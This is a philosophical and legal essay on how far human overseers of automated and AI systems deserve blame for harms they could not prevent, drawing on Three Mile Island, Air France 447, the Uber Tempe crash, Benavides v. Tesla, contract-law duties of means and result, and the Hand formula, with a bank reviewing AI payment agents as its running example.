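Walmsley suggests in *AI and the Value of Transparency* that where nobody can understand how a system reached an output, it may be enough for people to have the means to challenge that output. This is a more realistic standard for overseers than understanding. To meet it, an operator needs access to reasons that count against an output and the authority to act on them.

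Some of these reasons show that the output is wrong. If the supplier says on the phone that it has not changed its account, the reviewer knows that the invoice is false, whatever the agent's reasoning was. Other reasons show only that the output is unreliable. Suppose the software company has warned the bank that its agents often misread scanned invoices. When a scanned invoice arrives, the reviewer has no evidence that the agent misread this one, but she can no longer rely on its reading. Philosophers call the first kind of reason a "rebutting" defeater and the second an "undercutting" defeater.

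The bank can provide both kinds of reason. It can give her a supplier's payment history and a trustworthy phone number, which may contradict the agent, and it can mark the types of payment the agents have often got wrong. Undercutting reasons are especially useful when the agents' reasoning is opaque, because the engineers can learn that an agent fails on scanned invoices by counting its mistakes, without knowing why it makes them.

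Her authority has to match the reasons she is likely to have. If the bank lets her hold a payment only when she can prove fraud, she can act on the phone call but not on the warning about scanned invoices. She would then have to approve payments she has good reason to distrust. Letting her hold a payment on reasonable suspicion would fix this.

This standard doesn't cover failures that give no warning. In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) imagines a care home where robots help elderly residents stand up, adapting to each person's preferences. One resident, Tom, expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. For no reason anyone can discover, the combination makes the robot pull too hard and wrench his shoulders and wrists. A carer in the room would have had no grounds for stopping the robot beforehand.

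Porter argues that responsibility for such harms lies with the people who decided to delegate the task to the machine, both those who use it on the ground and those who designed and approved it. They needn't have foreseen the particular accident. Whether they are also to blame depends on whether they were negligent and whether the purpose of using the machine justified the risk to people like Tom. The bank's managers decided to delegate in this way when they put 50 agents in charge of its payments. If a payment goes wrong in a way that nobody could have recognised, the reviewer does not become responsible for that decision by clicking "approve".

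## What happens when overseers are blamed for harm they could not prevent?

If a payment goes wrong in a way nobody could have recognised, many people will still blame the reviewer because she clicked "approve". *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes this pattern in accidents involving machines much older than AI agents. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the impact of a crash. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for an accident. Designers, managers and regulators all influence what the system does, but most of the attention after an accident falls on whoever was at the controls. People then see the operator as the faulty part, which protects the technology's reputation.

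News coverage, accident reports and old rules about who is in charge can shift blame onto operators without anyone intending it, and Elish does not claim that companies plan it. She writes about how people perceive blame, mainly in the United States, not about legal liability. She gives no rule for how much blame an operator deserves, so we have to work that out case by case.

### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

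On 28 March 1979, over a third of the uranium core melted in a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe had accidentally cut off a flow of water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A valve then opened to release pressure and jammed open, so the cooling water drained away. No gauge showed the operators the water level in the reactor directly. They had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps.

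Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but it also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

The plant might have been fine if the operators had left the pumps on, but that doesn't mean they deserved blame. They made a sensible decision based on a misleading reading, and other competent operators might well have done the same. According to Elish, the plant's managers had known about the clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running.

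The crash of Air France Flight 447 is a harder case, because the pilots had a better chance of preventing it. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors during a flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot switched off, and the plane lost the protections that normally prevent a pilot from stalling it. One of the two junior pilots pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. Pointing the nose down to recover from a stall is a basic principle of flying, and Elish accepts that the crew should have had enough knowledge and time to do it. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

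However, the design of the plane made the right response harder to find. The nose was at times so high that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, as if he had made things worse. The pilots could not feel each other's movements through the controls, and at one point one pilot pushed forward while the other pulled back. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring highly automated Airbuses, so they had little practice flying by hand.

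Official rules made it easy to blame the pilots. US regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of an aircraft. Under the certification standards that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Nobody certifies whether the two work well together. If the autopilot gives the pilot that time and the plane still crashes, the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame.

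In May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal instead blamed the companies, convicting Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the AF447 crash and fining each the maximum of €225,000. According to Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*, the court overturned a 2023 acquittal and held the companies "solely and entirely responsible" because they could have dealt sooner with the known icing problem and with inadequate pilot training. Both companies said they would appeal (Newsday, 2026). Airbus (2026) objected that the ruling contradicts both the prosecutors' submissions and the investigating judges' 2019 decision to dismiss the case.

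"Solely" is too strong as a description of what caused the crash, because the pilots' errors contributed to it. It is easier to defend as a judgement about blame. A pilot who panics when faced with contradictory warnings in a situation he has hardly practised has not neglected his duty in the way that a pilot reading a newspaper would have.

Operators do not always become moral crumple zones. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Some technicians repeated a dose because the machine wrongly indicated that it had not delivered the first one. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose. By then, investigators had traced them to a software error, and the New York Times blamed a "computer mistake". Elish thinks operators are most at risk of blame right after a dramatic accident, when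 journalists need an explanation and investigators don't yet have one.

### The crash in Tempe

The case of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg is different because the driver was not doing her job. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night, away from any crossing. The car was driving itself, and the driver was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

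The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | The car | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Is travelling at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
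| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency but holds back its brakes for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Has her eyes on the road |
| 0.02 | Is travelling at 39 mph | Starts to steer away |

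The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the car hit Herzberg.

There is a strong case that the driver was at fault. Uber banned phones in its test cars and had trained her for at least three weeks. Yet her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed that she hadn't.

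She could also probably have prevented Herzberg's death. The street lights were bright enough and nothing blocked her view. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to avoid the crash. Some attentive drivers might still have been too slow to stop, but even late braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

Complacency is a poor excuse for the driver's watching a show, even though people are bad at monitoring machines that rarely fail. The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", meaning that people pay less attention to a system they have learned to trust. She had completed this route 73 times in self-driving mode, so she may well have become complacent. But her phone began streaming before the car reached a public road, so she did not try to concentrate and then gradually lose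 focus. She could have kept her eyes on the road, just as the reviewer who watches football at her desk could have kept hers on her work.

However, Uber had made the driver's attention almost the only protection for pedestrians. Its software was not designed to account for people crossing a road away from a crossing, although the company trained its drivers to expect this. When an emergency called for very hard braking, the software waited one second in case of a false alarm, without warning the driver. If the car could no longer avoid a crash, the software would not brake hard to reduce the impact.

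The Volvo that Uber had modified came with automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled while its own software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with this system on, assuming that the car's sensors worked perfectly. The system prevented the collision in 17 simulations and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three.

Uber also removed a human safeguard about five months before the crash, when it cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. It knew that some drivers used their phones, because it had caught 18 of them over about ten months, firing nine and retraining nine. There were probably others it did not catch.

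The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor safety practices, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. The agency does not assign fault, so these findings are not a ranking of guilt, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

Prosecutors pursued a case against the driver but not the company. In 2019 they announced that they had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

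So the driver deserved some of the blame, but Uber deserved a good deal too. Uber's later changes show how much it could have done. When the company resumed testing, it left Volvo's emergency brakes on, put a second person back in each car, and installed cameras that alerted drivers who looked away from the road for several seconds. It had considered Volvo's braking system incompatible with its own because their radars interfered with each other, but its engineers solved that by changing the frequency of Uber's radars.

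### Benavides v. Tesla

In a civil case, a jury can divide fault between a driver and a manufacturer. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle and the two people beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

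In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) gives the driver's share as 67%. Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensation was $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. The driver, McGee, had already settled with the victims.

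Tesla argued that McGee was solely to blame, noting that he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed. The victims' lawyer said that the system was defective and that Tesla had released it before it was safe. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla appealed, and in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in summer 2026.

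The verdict blames both the driver and the company. Its percentages have to add up to 100 because they divide the damages, but moral blame does not have to be divided this way. Suppose two lifeguards are both watching videos while a child drowns, and either could have saved her. Each seems as much to blame as if they had been the only lifeguard on duty. Similarly, Uber's failings did not make it more acceptable for its driver to watch television, and her conduct did not make Uber's decisions any safer.

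### How do people assign blame?

In the surveys about "ought implies can" described earlier, people rarely blamed a lifeguard who could reach only one of two swimmers. Those participants knew what she could and couldn't do, but people judging a real accident often don't know what those involved could have done. Elish describes a mismatch between the control operators have and the control others imagine they have. Someone who reads that the operators switched off the emergency pumps, but not that their gauge was misleading, will naturally think they were careless.

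*In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports two experiments that suggest telling people about a design failure does not reduce the blame they give the operator. The 780 participants read about a hospital AI system that wrongly gave a patient low priority, after which the patient died. They rated the responsibility of the system, the IT staff who had designed it, a nurse and the hospital's board.

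In the first experiment, whether the nurse had to approve the system's decisions or could only intervene in them made little difference. The ratings of all three human parties changed clearly only when she had no role in overseeing the system. So people may assign about as much blame to someone who watches 50 agents and can halt them as to someone who approves every payment, even though the watcher can much more easily overlook a payment.

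The second experiment varied whether the hospital's arrangement met the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. This affected how much responsibility participants assigned to the IT staff and the board, but had no detectable effect on their ratings of the nurse. The researchers concluded that design failures shift blame towards people higher up, but that being close to the decision still matters. The effects were small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board.

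The participants may have been fair to the nurse. If she neglected a check she could have made, a badly designed system might make the board more blameworthy without making her less blameworthy, as with the two lifeguards. But if the design prevented her from noticing the mistake, their ratings of her blame should have fallen, and participants who kept blaming her would have been treating her as a moral crumple zone.

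Overseers may also misjudge their own responsibility. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, people who had only one available action felt less responsible for a crash than the other groups did, but they did not hold the system's developer more responsible. Restricting an overseer's choices may therefore make her feel less responsible without making anyone think that the developer should step in. The other groups felt more responsible even though the crash they had just seen was unavoidable. They may have been thinking of earlier crashes that they could have prevented, but some overseers may also blame themselves for harm they could not have stopped.

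### When does an overseer deserve part of the blame?

A useful test is whether a conscientious and competent person with the same tools, training and time would probably have made the same mistake. If so, it is wrong to blame the overseer for the harm. The operators at Three Mile Island seem to pass this test, but the driver in Tempe does not. The imagined person must have the same training as the overseer. An expert in recovering from stalls might have saved Air France 447, but that would not show that pilots with little practice at it were careless.

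Sometimes even a conscientious person would have had only a chance of preventing the harm. Suppose the bank reviewer is watching football when a fraudulent payment arrives with a faint warning that attentive reviewers notice 60% of the time. She is plainly to blame for not looking, but less clearly to blame for the customer's loss, since there was a 40% chance it would have happened anyway. It is most accurate to say that she deprived the customer of a good chance of keeping the money. If attentive reviewers noticed the warning only 1% of the time, she would have been just as lazy, but it would be misleading to say that her laziness cost the customer his savings.

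The test does not assess the bank, whose managers might deserve serious blame for relying on a faint warning, whether or not the reviewer was watching football. To judge them, we would have to ask what conscientious managers would have done in their place. Investigators who examine only the reviewer's conduct can judge her correctly and still protect the bank from scrutiny.

### Does accepting the job mean accepting the blame?

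The bank might say that the reviewer knew the risks and took the salary. Accepting a job can give someone new duties, as when the driver in Tempe agreed to watch the road. But she is to blame because she broke a promise she could have kept, not because she agreed to be blamed.

Nobody can become blameworthy just by agreeing to take the blame. An innocent man who agrees to serve a friend's prison sentence takes on the punishment but not the guilt. The same goes for a reviewer whose contract gives her "full responsibility" for every payment.

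An overseer can accept a cost, like the driver of a hire car who agrees to pay towards repairs. She might agree to lose part of her bonus whenever a fraudulent payment gets through. This could be fair if she knew how often it would happen, her pay reflected the risk, and she could realistically have refused.

A better argument for the bank is that some jobs seem to include taking the blame. Government ministers sometimes resign over mistakes by officials they have never met, and many people think they should. But a minister can usually change how her department works, and she is answerable for it. Being answerable for something means that others can legitimately demand that you explain and justify it, whether or not you are to blame. The reviewer is answerable for how she checked the payments, but not for the number of agents or the size of the review team, because she has no say in either.

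Her acceptance of the job matters more once she knows she can't do it. Suppose she realises after a month that she can't properly check most payments, but signs a statement every evening saying that she has. Customers and auditors may rely on that statement, so she can deserve blame for misleading them, although less if she reasonably feared losing her job. If she had told her manager and refused to sign, she would not deserve even that blame.

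### Would excusing overseers make them careless?

A reviewer who is excused only for harm that careful work would not have prevented still has reason to look closely, because she can expect blame for anything she misses through carelessness. Blaming her for the unpreventable harm as well can't make her prevent it next time.

It is hard to tell a careless reviewer from one who could not have detected the fraud, since both can claim that it was impossible to detect. In Tempe, the cameras and phone records showed what the driver had been doing. The bank could check whether its reviewer opened the supplier's records before approving the payment, and give the same payment to other reviewers under the same conditions to see whether they notice anything wrong.

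The drone experiment doesn't show whether people who feel less responsible take less care, because the participants who felt least responsible had no unsafe options left to choose.

Uber's experience suggests that the threat of punishment does little when checks are rare. Drivers could lose their jobs for using a phone, and some did, but others could expect to get away with it because the company rarely looked at its recordings. After the crash, Uber introduced alerts that could bring a driver's eyes back to the road before any harm occurred, which punishment after the fact could not do.

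Blaming overseers for things they can't help may even make oversight worse. A reviewer who expects blame for every fraud has a reason to reject honest payments and to keep quiet about her near misses. Aviation authorities have long recognised that fear of blame discourages reporting. In the United States, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional rule violations to a scheme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, because the authorities want to learn about mistakes before they cause accidents. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, so a similar scheme for drivers would not protect someone who chose to watch television at the wheel.

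The same concern about incentives applies to the bank, which has more power than the reviewer to prevent fraud. If the bank expects everyone to blame its one reviewer, it has less reason to hire the eight others that proper checks would require.

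## Must an overseer prevent harm, or only take proper care?

The bank cannot fairly demand that its reviewer stop every harmful payment, but perhaps it can demand that she check payments with proper care. A careful person can fulfil that duty even when a fraud gets through, but proper care may also take more time than the reviewer has.

### The surgeon and the carrier

In the 1920s the French jurist René Demogue distinguished two kinds of contractual obligation. An obligation of result is a duty to bring about an outcome, and a person breaches it if the outcome doesn't occur. An obligation of means is a duty to take proper care, which a person can fulfil even if harm follows.

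Under French law, a carrier who agrees to deliver a crate has an obligation of result. If the crate never arrives, he has breached that obligation however carefully he drove, and the law excuses him only in narrow circumstances, such as an overwhelming event that nobody could have foreseen. A surgeon normally has only an obligation of means. In 1936 France's highest civil court held that a doctor promises attentive care in line with current medical knowledge, not a cure, so a surgeon whose patient dies may still have done everything she agreed to do.

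The distinction also affects who has to prove what. The owner of the crate only has to show that it didn't arrive, while the patient's family has to show that the surgeon was careless. An obligation of means therefore favours the person bound by it over the victim. French lawyers also recognise an intermediate kind of obligation, in which the court presumes carelessness unless the defendant proves that he took proper care.

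Gardner (2001), in *Obligations and Outcomes in the Law of Torts*, makes much the same distinction between obligations to succeed and obligations to try. A drunk driver who happens to miss every pedestrian has fulfilled an obligation not to injure anyone, while a driver who took every precaution may have breached it. Care makes no difference to whether someone has fulfilled an obligation to succeed, so such an obligation is not a demand for extreme care.

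According to Gardner, the law of negligence combines a duty to prevent harm with a duty to take care. It obliges people not to injure others through lack of care, so a person breaches it only if she was careless and someone was hurt as a result. If the reviewer watches football instead of checking payments on a day when no fraudulent ones arrive, she has neglected her job, but no customer can sue over it.

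Some duties that sound like obligations of result are obligations of means. Under the law of the sea, a state that sponsors a company to mine the deep seabed has a "responsibility to ensure" that the company follows the rules. In a 2011 advisory opinion, the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of an international tribunal in Hamburg, concluded that the state does not have to guarantee the company's compliance, but must use adequate means and do its utmost to secure it. The chamber added that riskier activities require more care, and that measures that are good enough today may not be once people know more.

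The sponsoring state resembles an overseer because it is accountable for how it supervises someone else's activities. If the reviewer's contract requires her to "ensure" that no harmful payment goes out, it would be reasonable to read that as a demanding duty of care too.

### Which kind of duty does the reviewer have?

The *Principles of International Commercial Contracts* (UNIDROIT, 2016), published by an intergovernmental institute that works on harmonising private law, use the same distinction. Under Article 5.1.4, someone with a duty to achieve a specific result must achieve it, while someone with a duty of best efforts must make the efforts that "a reasonable person of the same kind in the same circumstances" would make. Article 5.1.5 lists four factors for telling the duties apart: the wording of the contract, its price and other terms, the normal risk of failing to achieve the result,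 and the other party's ability to influence the performance.

These principles are for commercial contracts, not employment like the reviewer's, but the factors are sensible ones to apply to her. The wording favours the bank because her manager told her to stop every harmful payment, but the price doesn't. She earns an ordinary salary, and anyone who guaranteed the bank against fraud would charge far more, since a single invoice may be worth €20,000. The risk of failure is high because some fraudulent payments look just like legitimate ones.

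The last factor is especially important for overseers. The bank decides how many agents it runs, what the reviewer sees and how long she has for each payment. A surgeon could hardly guarantee the result of an operation if the patient chose the instruments and decided when the surgeon had to stop. So the reviewer's duty to catch fraud should be an obligation of means, whatever her manager said. Trans-Lex, a database of transnational commercial law, notes that parties who are uncertain, when they make a contract, whether performance will succeed may use a best-efforts clause to weaken the duty.

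A job can include both kinds of duty. The bank could require the reviewer never to share her password and never to approve a payment above €50,000 without a colleague's signature. These are obligations of result, and they are fair because she can easily fulfil them. The bank can also take on an obligation of result by promising to refund customers who lose money to fraud, since it can pay them even if it cannot prevent every fraud.

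### Proper care can be impossible too

An obligation of means deals well with fraud that nobody could have recognised. If the reviewer checks a payment properly and finds nothing wrong, she has done her duty, even if the money goes to a fraudster.

A duty of proper care doesn't help when she has no time to take that care. Suppose the bank defines proper care as a five-minute check of every payment. On the quieter day described earlier, 100 payments reach her in an hour, so she has 36 seconds for each. Checking each hour's payments properly would take her 500 minutes, so the new duty is also impossible, and by "ought implies can" she doesn't have it.

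If the new duty to spend five minutes checking each payment did bind her, it would in one respect be worse than the old duty to stop every harmful payment. She would breach the old duty only when a harmful payment got through, but she would be in breach of the new one all day. After any fraud, the bank could then show that she had neglected her duty.

The bank could avoid this by redefining proper care as a 36-second look. The reviewer can do that, but it may not protect anyone. The UNIDROIT standard has a similar weakness if the bank applies it only to her. A reasonable person "in the same circumstances" would also have 36 seconds, or 18 if the bank doubled the number of agents. She could fulfil her duty at any pace the bank chose, while customers became less and less safe. That standard is fair to her, but the bank can't use it to show that it has taken proper care itself, because it created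 the circumstances.

### Can the law demand more care than a person can give?

The bank might object that courts hold people to standards they can't meet. The classic example is *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English decision from 1837. According to Petersen's brief of the case, Menlove had a haystack near two of Vaughan's cottages. Neighbours repeatedly warned him that it was a fire hazard, but he left it there and put a chimney through it as a precaution. The hay burst into flames, and the fire destroyed the cottages.

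In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, the defendant argued that the jury should have asked only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his judgement. According to Justia's report of the case, his lawyers said that if he had, he should not be liable for "the misfortune of not possessing the highest order of intelligence". The court rejected this argument and asked what a person of ordinary prudence would have done. Lawyers call this an objective standard of care because it doesn't vary with the defendant's abilities.

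Menlove may have been reckless rather than stupid, since he reportedly told one neighbour he would "chance it". Nettleship v Weston (1971) is a clearer example of the law requiring something a person couldn't do. A learner driver on her third lesson hit a lamp post and injured her instructor, and the English Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent, experienced driver. Lord Denning, one of the judges, accepted that a learner may not be morally at fault, but thought she should bear the risk because she was insured.

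Courts have good reasons to use an objective standard when deciding who pays for harm. It's hard to know how clever or skilful someone is, and Vaughan's cottages were just as badly burnt whether or not Menlove understood the danger. The Seabed Disputes Chamber similarly refused to set a generally lower standard for developing countries, because it feared that mining companies would look for sponsors that had to supervise them less strictly.

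If the objective standard only determines who pays, it doesn't conflict with "ought implies can", since the learner driver and her insurer were able to pay. But courts also say that she breached a duty of care, which suggests that she had a duty she was unable to fulfil.

Gardner accepts this. He thinks that someone who tries as hard as he can and still falls short had an obligation to try harder than he could. He sees no general reason why people should have obligations only if they can fulfil them, and he regards an appeal to "ought implies can" as a restatement of that assumption. He also does not think such obligations are unfair, except to people such as young infants and the seriously mentally ill.

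Gardner's *Reasons and Abilities* (2013) helps to explain this view, though it discusses reasons and leaves duties aside. Someone whose wheelchair doesn't fit through bus doors can't travel by bus, but she has a reason to campaign for wider doors. The simplest explanation is that she already has a reason to travel by bus. She has no reason to try to force her way in, because that wouldn't help. Gardner uses this example to answer David Copp's objection that reasons to do the impossible would be pointless.

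The same seems true of the reviewer. She has a reason to stop a fraud that she can't detect, since a customer will lose his savings. That gives her a reason to ask for more time, but not to attempt 100 five-minute checks in an hour.

Figueroa Rubio (2024), in *Interpreting Action with Norms*, tries to keep "ought implies can" in law by giving "can" two meanings. He discusses the philosopher Moti Mizrahi's example, in which a commander orders an army medic to treat a wounded soldier, but the medic is paralysed by fear. Figueroa Rubio thinks the medic has a duty to treat the soldier but shouldn't be held responsible for failing to.

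He explains this by distinguishing rules of conduct from rules of imputation. Rules of conduct require people to do only what is possible in general. Medics can treat wounded soldiers, so the rule gives this medic a duty, but a law that ordered people to kill the dead would give nobody a duty. Judges use rules of imputation to decide when to attribute a breach to someone, which depends partly on what that person could do at the time.

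Figueroa Rubio adds that a rule creates no obligation if the opportunity to comply will never arise. An example borrowed from *The Little Prince* is a general whose king orders him to turn into a seabird. The king admits that the general's disobedience would be the king's own fault. The reviewer is in a similar position, because nobody at her desk would ever have the opportunity to check all 100 payments. This is a reply to the bank if it argues that she has a duty to check each payment, and only an excuse for failing, because checking a payment for five minutes is possible in general.

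Gardner's view doesn't support the bank's demand either. He holds that people have no reason to do what no conceivable human being could do, such as leap over the stars, and that an obligation is a kind of reason, so he sees some truth in "ought implies can". Although he and Figueroa Rubio disagree about the principle, neither gives the bank a good argument that one person can have a duty to do 500 minutes of work in an hour. Even an ordinary, competent reviewer would fail to do that, whereas Menlove and the learner driver failed to do what an ordinary, competent person could have done.

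The objective standard would matter if the bank gave its reviewers enough time. Suppose it hires eight more, and one of the nine still misses changed account numbers that the others notice, even though he tries just as hard. A court might call his checks careless and make the bank compensate the customer. He wouldn't deserve blame, because he did his best, but the bank should retrain him or give him other work, and he shouldn't hide the problem.

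### What would proper care cost the bank?

American courts often decide whether someone took reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand put this into a formula in 1947, in a case that happened to concern an absent overseer. A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank after its attendant had been away for 21 hours. Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if:

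B < P × L

Hand concluded that the owner should have had an attendant on board during working hours in daylight.

Suppose the bank would have to pay €400,000 a year for the eight extra reviewers, and that hiring them would avert a 2% yearly chance of a €30 million loss. Then:

P × L = 0.02 × €30,000,000 = €600,000

Hiring more reviewers would cost €200,000 less than the loss it would prevent on average, so the bank is negligent if it doesn't hire them. It can't defend itself by saying that its one reviewer worked as hard as she could. She had no power to hire anyone, and she couldn't make up the missing 440 minutes of checking in every hour, however hard she worked.

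P must be the amount by which the precaution would reduce the chance of the loss. If that chance is 2% now and would still be 1% with nine reviewers, hiring them saves €300,000 a year on average, which is less than they cost. The bank would break even if hiring them cut the chance by about 1.3 percentage points. It should also consider cheaper precautions. If automated rules and one extra reviewer would make customers equally safe, the bank could hire one person instead of eight without being negligent, but it would be negligent if it took neither precaution.

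The formula is a limited test of fairness. It treats a €30 million loss as equally bad whether it falls on one insurance company or on a thousand pensioners. And if extra reviewers would cost more than they save, the bank may not be negligent for doing without them, but its existing reviewer still can't do the work they would have done. Perhaps nobody was careless, in which case the customer needs a claim that doesn't depend on fault.

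In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, an article in the digest of a Harvard law journal, Htin applies the formula to people who oversee AI. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system because it can detect tumours from patterns that doctors can't see. No doctor could then check its output by eye, so Htin suggests that B "effectively approaches infinity" and the formula either fails or implies that nobody was negligent.

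That is right about the doctor's eyesight but not necessarily about the hospital. If one precaution has an infinite cost, others may not. The hospital might be able to order a biopsy or a different kind of scan before anyone operates. Similarly, the bank's reviewer can't spend five minutes checking every payment, but the bank can have those checks done for €400,000 a year. Before using the formula, we have to specify whose precaution we are costing.

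Htin's proposals fit this point. He would treat deployers as negligent if they put a person in the loop without designing the job around what people can do, or without training them for the system's failures. He would also put duties on developers and require companies to report serious failures and near misses to a central database. These reports would give courts better estimates of P and make them less tempted to infer carelessness just because something went wrong.

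### Does a duty of care reward paperwork?

Companies may fulfil obligations of means only on paper. A customer can see whether his money has disappeared but not whether the bank took proper care, so the bank has a reason to produce documents that look like evidence of care. It might give the reviewer a form with five boxes to tick for each payment, including "account number verified", and she could tick all five in ten seconds without verifying anything.

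Htin proposes a way the law might encourage this. When an AI causes harm, the law would presume that its developer was negligent unless the developer could produce documents proving that it followed a recognised risk management framework, such as the one issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. He notes that Texas already protects developers who comply with that framework or a similar one. But a developer could follow every step of a framework and still sell a system that nobody can oversee.

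Part of the answer comes from Gardner, who calls care productive only if it makes success more likely. Beyond a certain point, more care achieves nothing or backfires, as when a tightrope walker practises all afternoon and falls because he is tired. An obligation to prevent harm can't require unproductive care. The bank's form leaves the reviewer only 26 of her 36 seconds to look at the payment, so it probably makes fraud more likely. By Gardner's standard, filling it in isn't part of taking proper care.

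Courts and regulators still have to distinguish productive care from unproductive care. They could ask the bank how many planted errors its reviewer catches with and without the form. They could also check whether the recorded reviews were possible in the time available. If the file shows that one person completed 100 five-minute checks between ten and eleven, that is good evidence that the checks didn't happen and that her managers should have known.

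Records have a proper use, as they did after the crash in Tempe. Htin calls compliance with a recognised standard "prima facie evidence" of reasonable care, meaning it counts unless someone produces better evidence against it. This treatment is defensible if victims can get the test results and logs needed to challenge it. If compliance were a complete defence, companies would have little reason to find out whether their precautions worked.

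An obligation of result avoids the problem, because nobody can use documents to excuse a breach. Imposing one on the reviewer would again demand the impossible. But if the bank had to refund defrauded customers, it would save money by hiring more reviewers whenever they cost less than the refunds they prevented, however good its paperwork looked.

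## Who must make effective oversight possible?

A bank that has to refund defrauded customers has a financial reason to hire more reviewers. It may also have a moral duty to hire them, even though no reviewer ever had a duty to stop every fraud. A secondary duty is a duty to create or preserve the ability to fulfil another duty. The student who went to the cinema neglected his secondary duty to stay able to write his paper. The bank's reviewer, however, never had the ability to do her whole task, so somebody would have to create it.

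The argument that someone must make effective oversight possible is incomplete. Roughly, the argument is that a reviewer who could pick out the harmful payments would have a duty to stop them, and that someone ought to give her this ability because someone can do so without undue burden. But people have no general duty to acquire every ability that would give them new duties.

### Arranging the world so that people can do their duty

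The idea of secondary duties owes a lot to work on moral dilemmas. A man who promises to be in Paris and in Rome on the same afternoon can't keep both promises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1980 that such conflicts don't make our moral rules inconsistent, because there are possible circumstances in which people could obey them all. She also concluded that people ought to arrange their lives and institutions to avoid such conflicts, which for this man would have meant checking his diary before making the second promise.

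4TU's lecture slides *engineering ethics* present her idea as a second-order obligation that arises when people ought to do two things. Van den Hoven, Lokhorst and Van de Poel (2011) apply it to technology in *Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload*. They think technology can resolve moral problems as well as cause them. Moral overload means having more obligations than one can fulfil.

The Eastern Scheldt barrier in the Netherlands shows how engineers can reduce a conflict between two goals. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in 1953, the government planned to close off this sea inlet with a dam, which would have protected people but destroyed the tidal wildlife and the shellfish beds. Engineers instead built a barrier with gates that stay open in normal weather and close during storms. The bank could similarly redesign the reviewer's job so that she can stop more fraud without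 holding up honest payments.

It has to do this before the fraud arrives. *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* points out that governments had made dilemmas more likely through earlier decisions, such as cutting health budgets. The reviewer can do little about the size of her team at 10:14, when a fraudulent transfer is on her screen, but her managers could have changed it months earlier.

### From "ought to do it" to "ought to become able to do it"

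One way to derive a secondary duty uses a principle of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. If doing A necessarily brings about B, and someone ought to do A, then they ought to do B:

□(A → B) → (O(A) → O(B))

Stopping a fraud requires the ability to stop it, so it may seem that anyone who ought to stop a fraud ought to have that ability.

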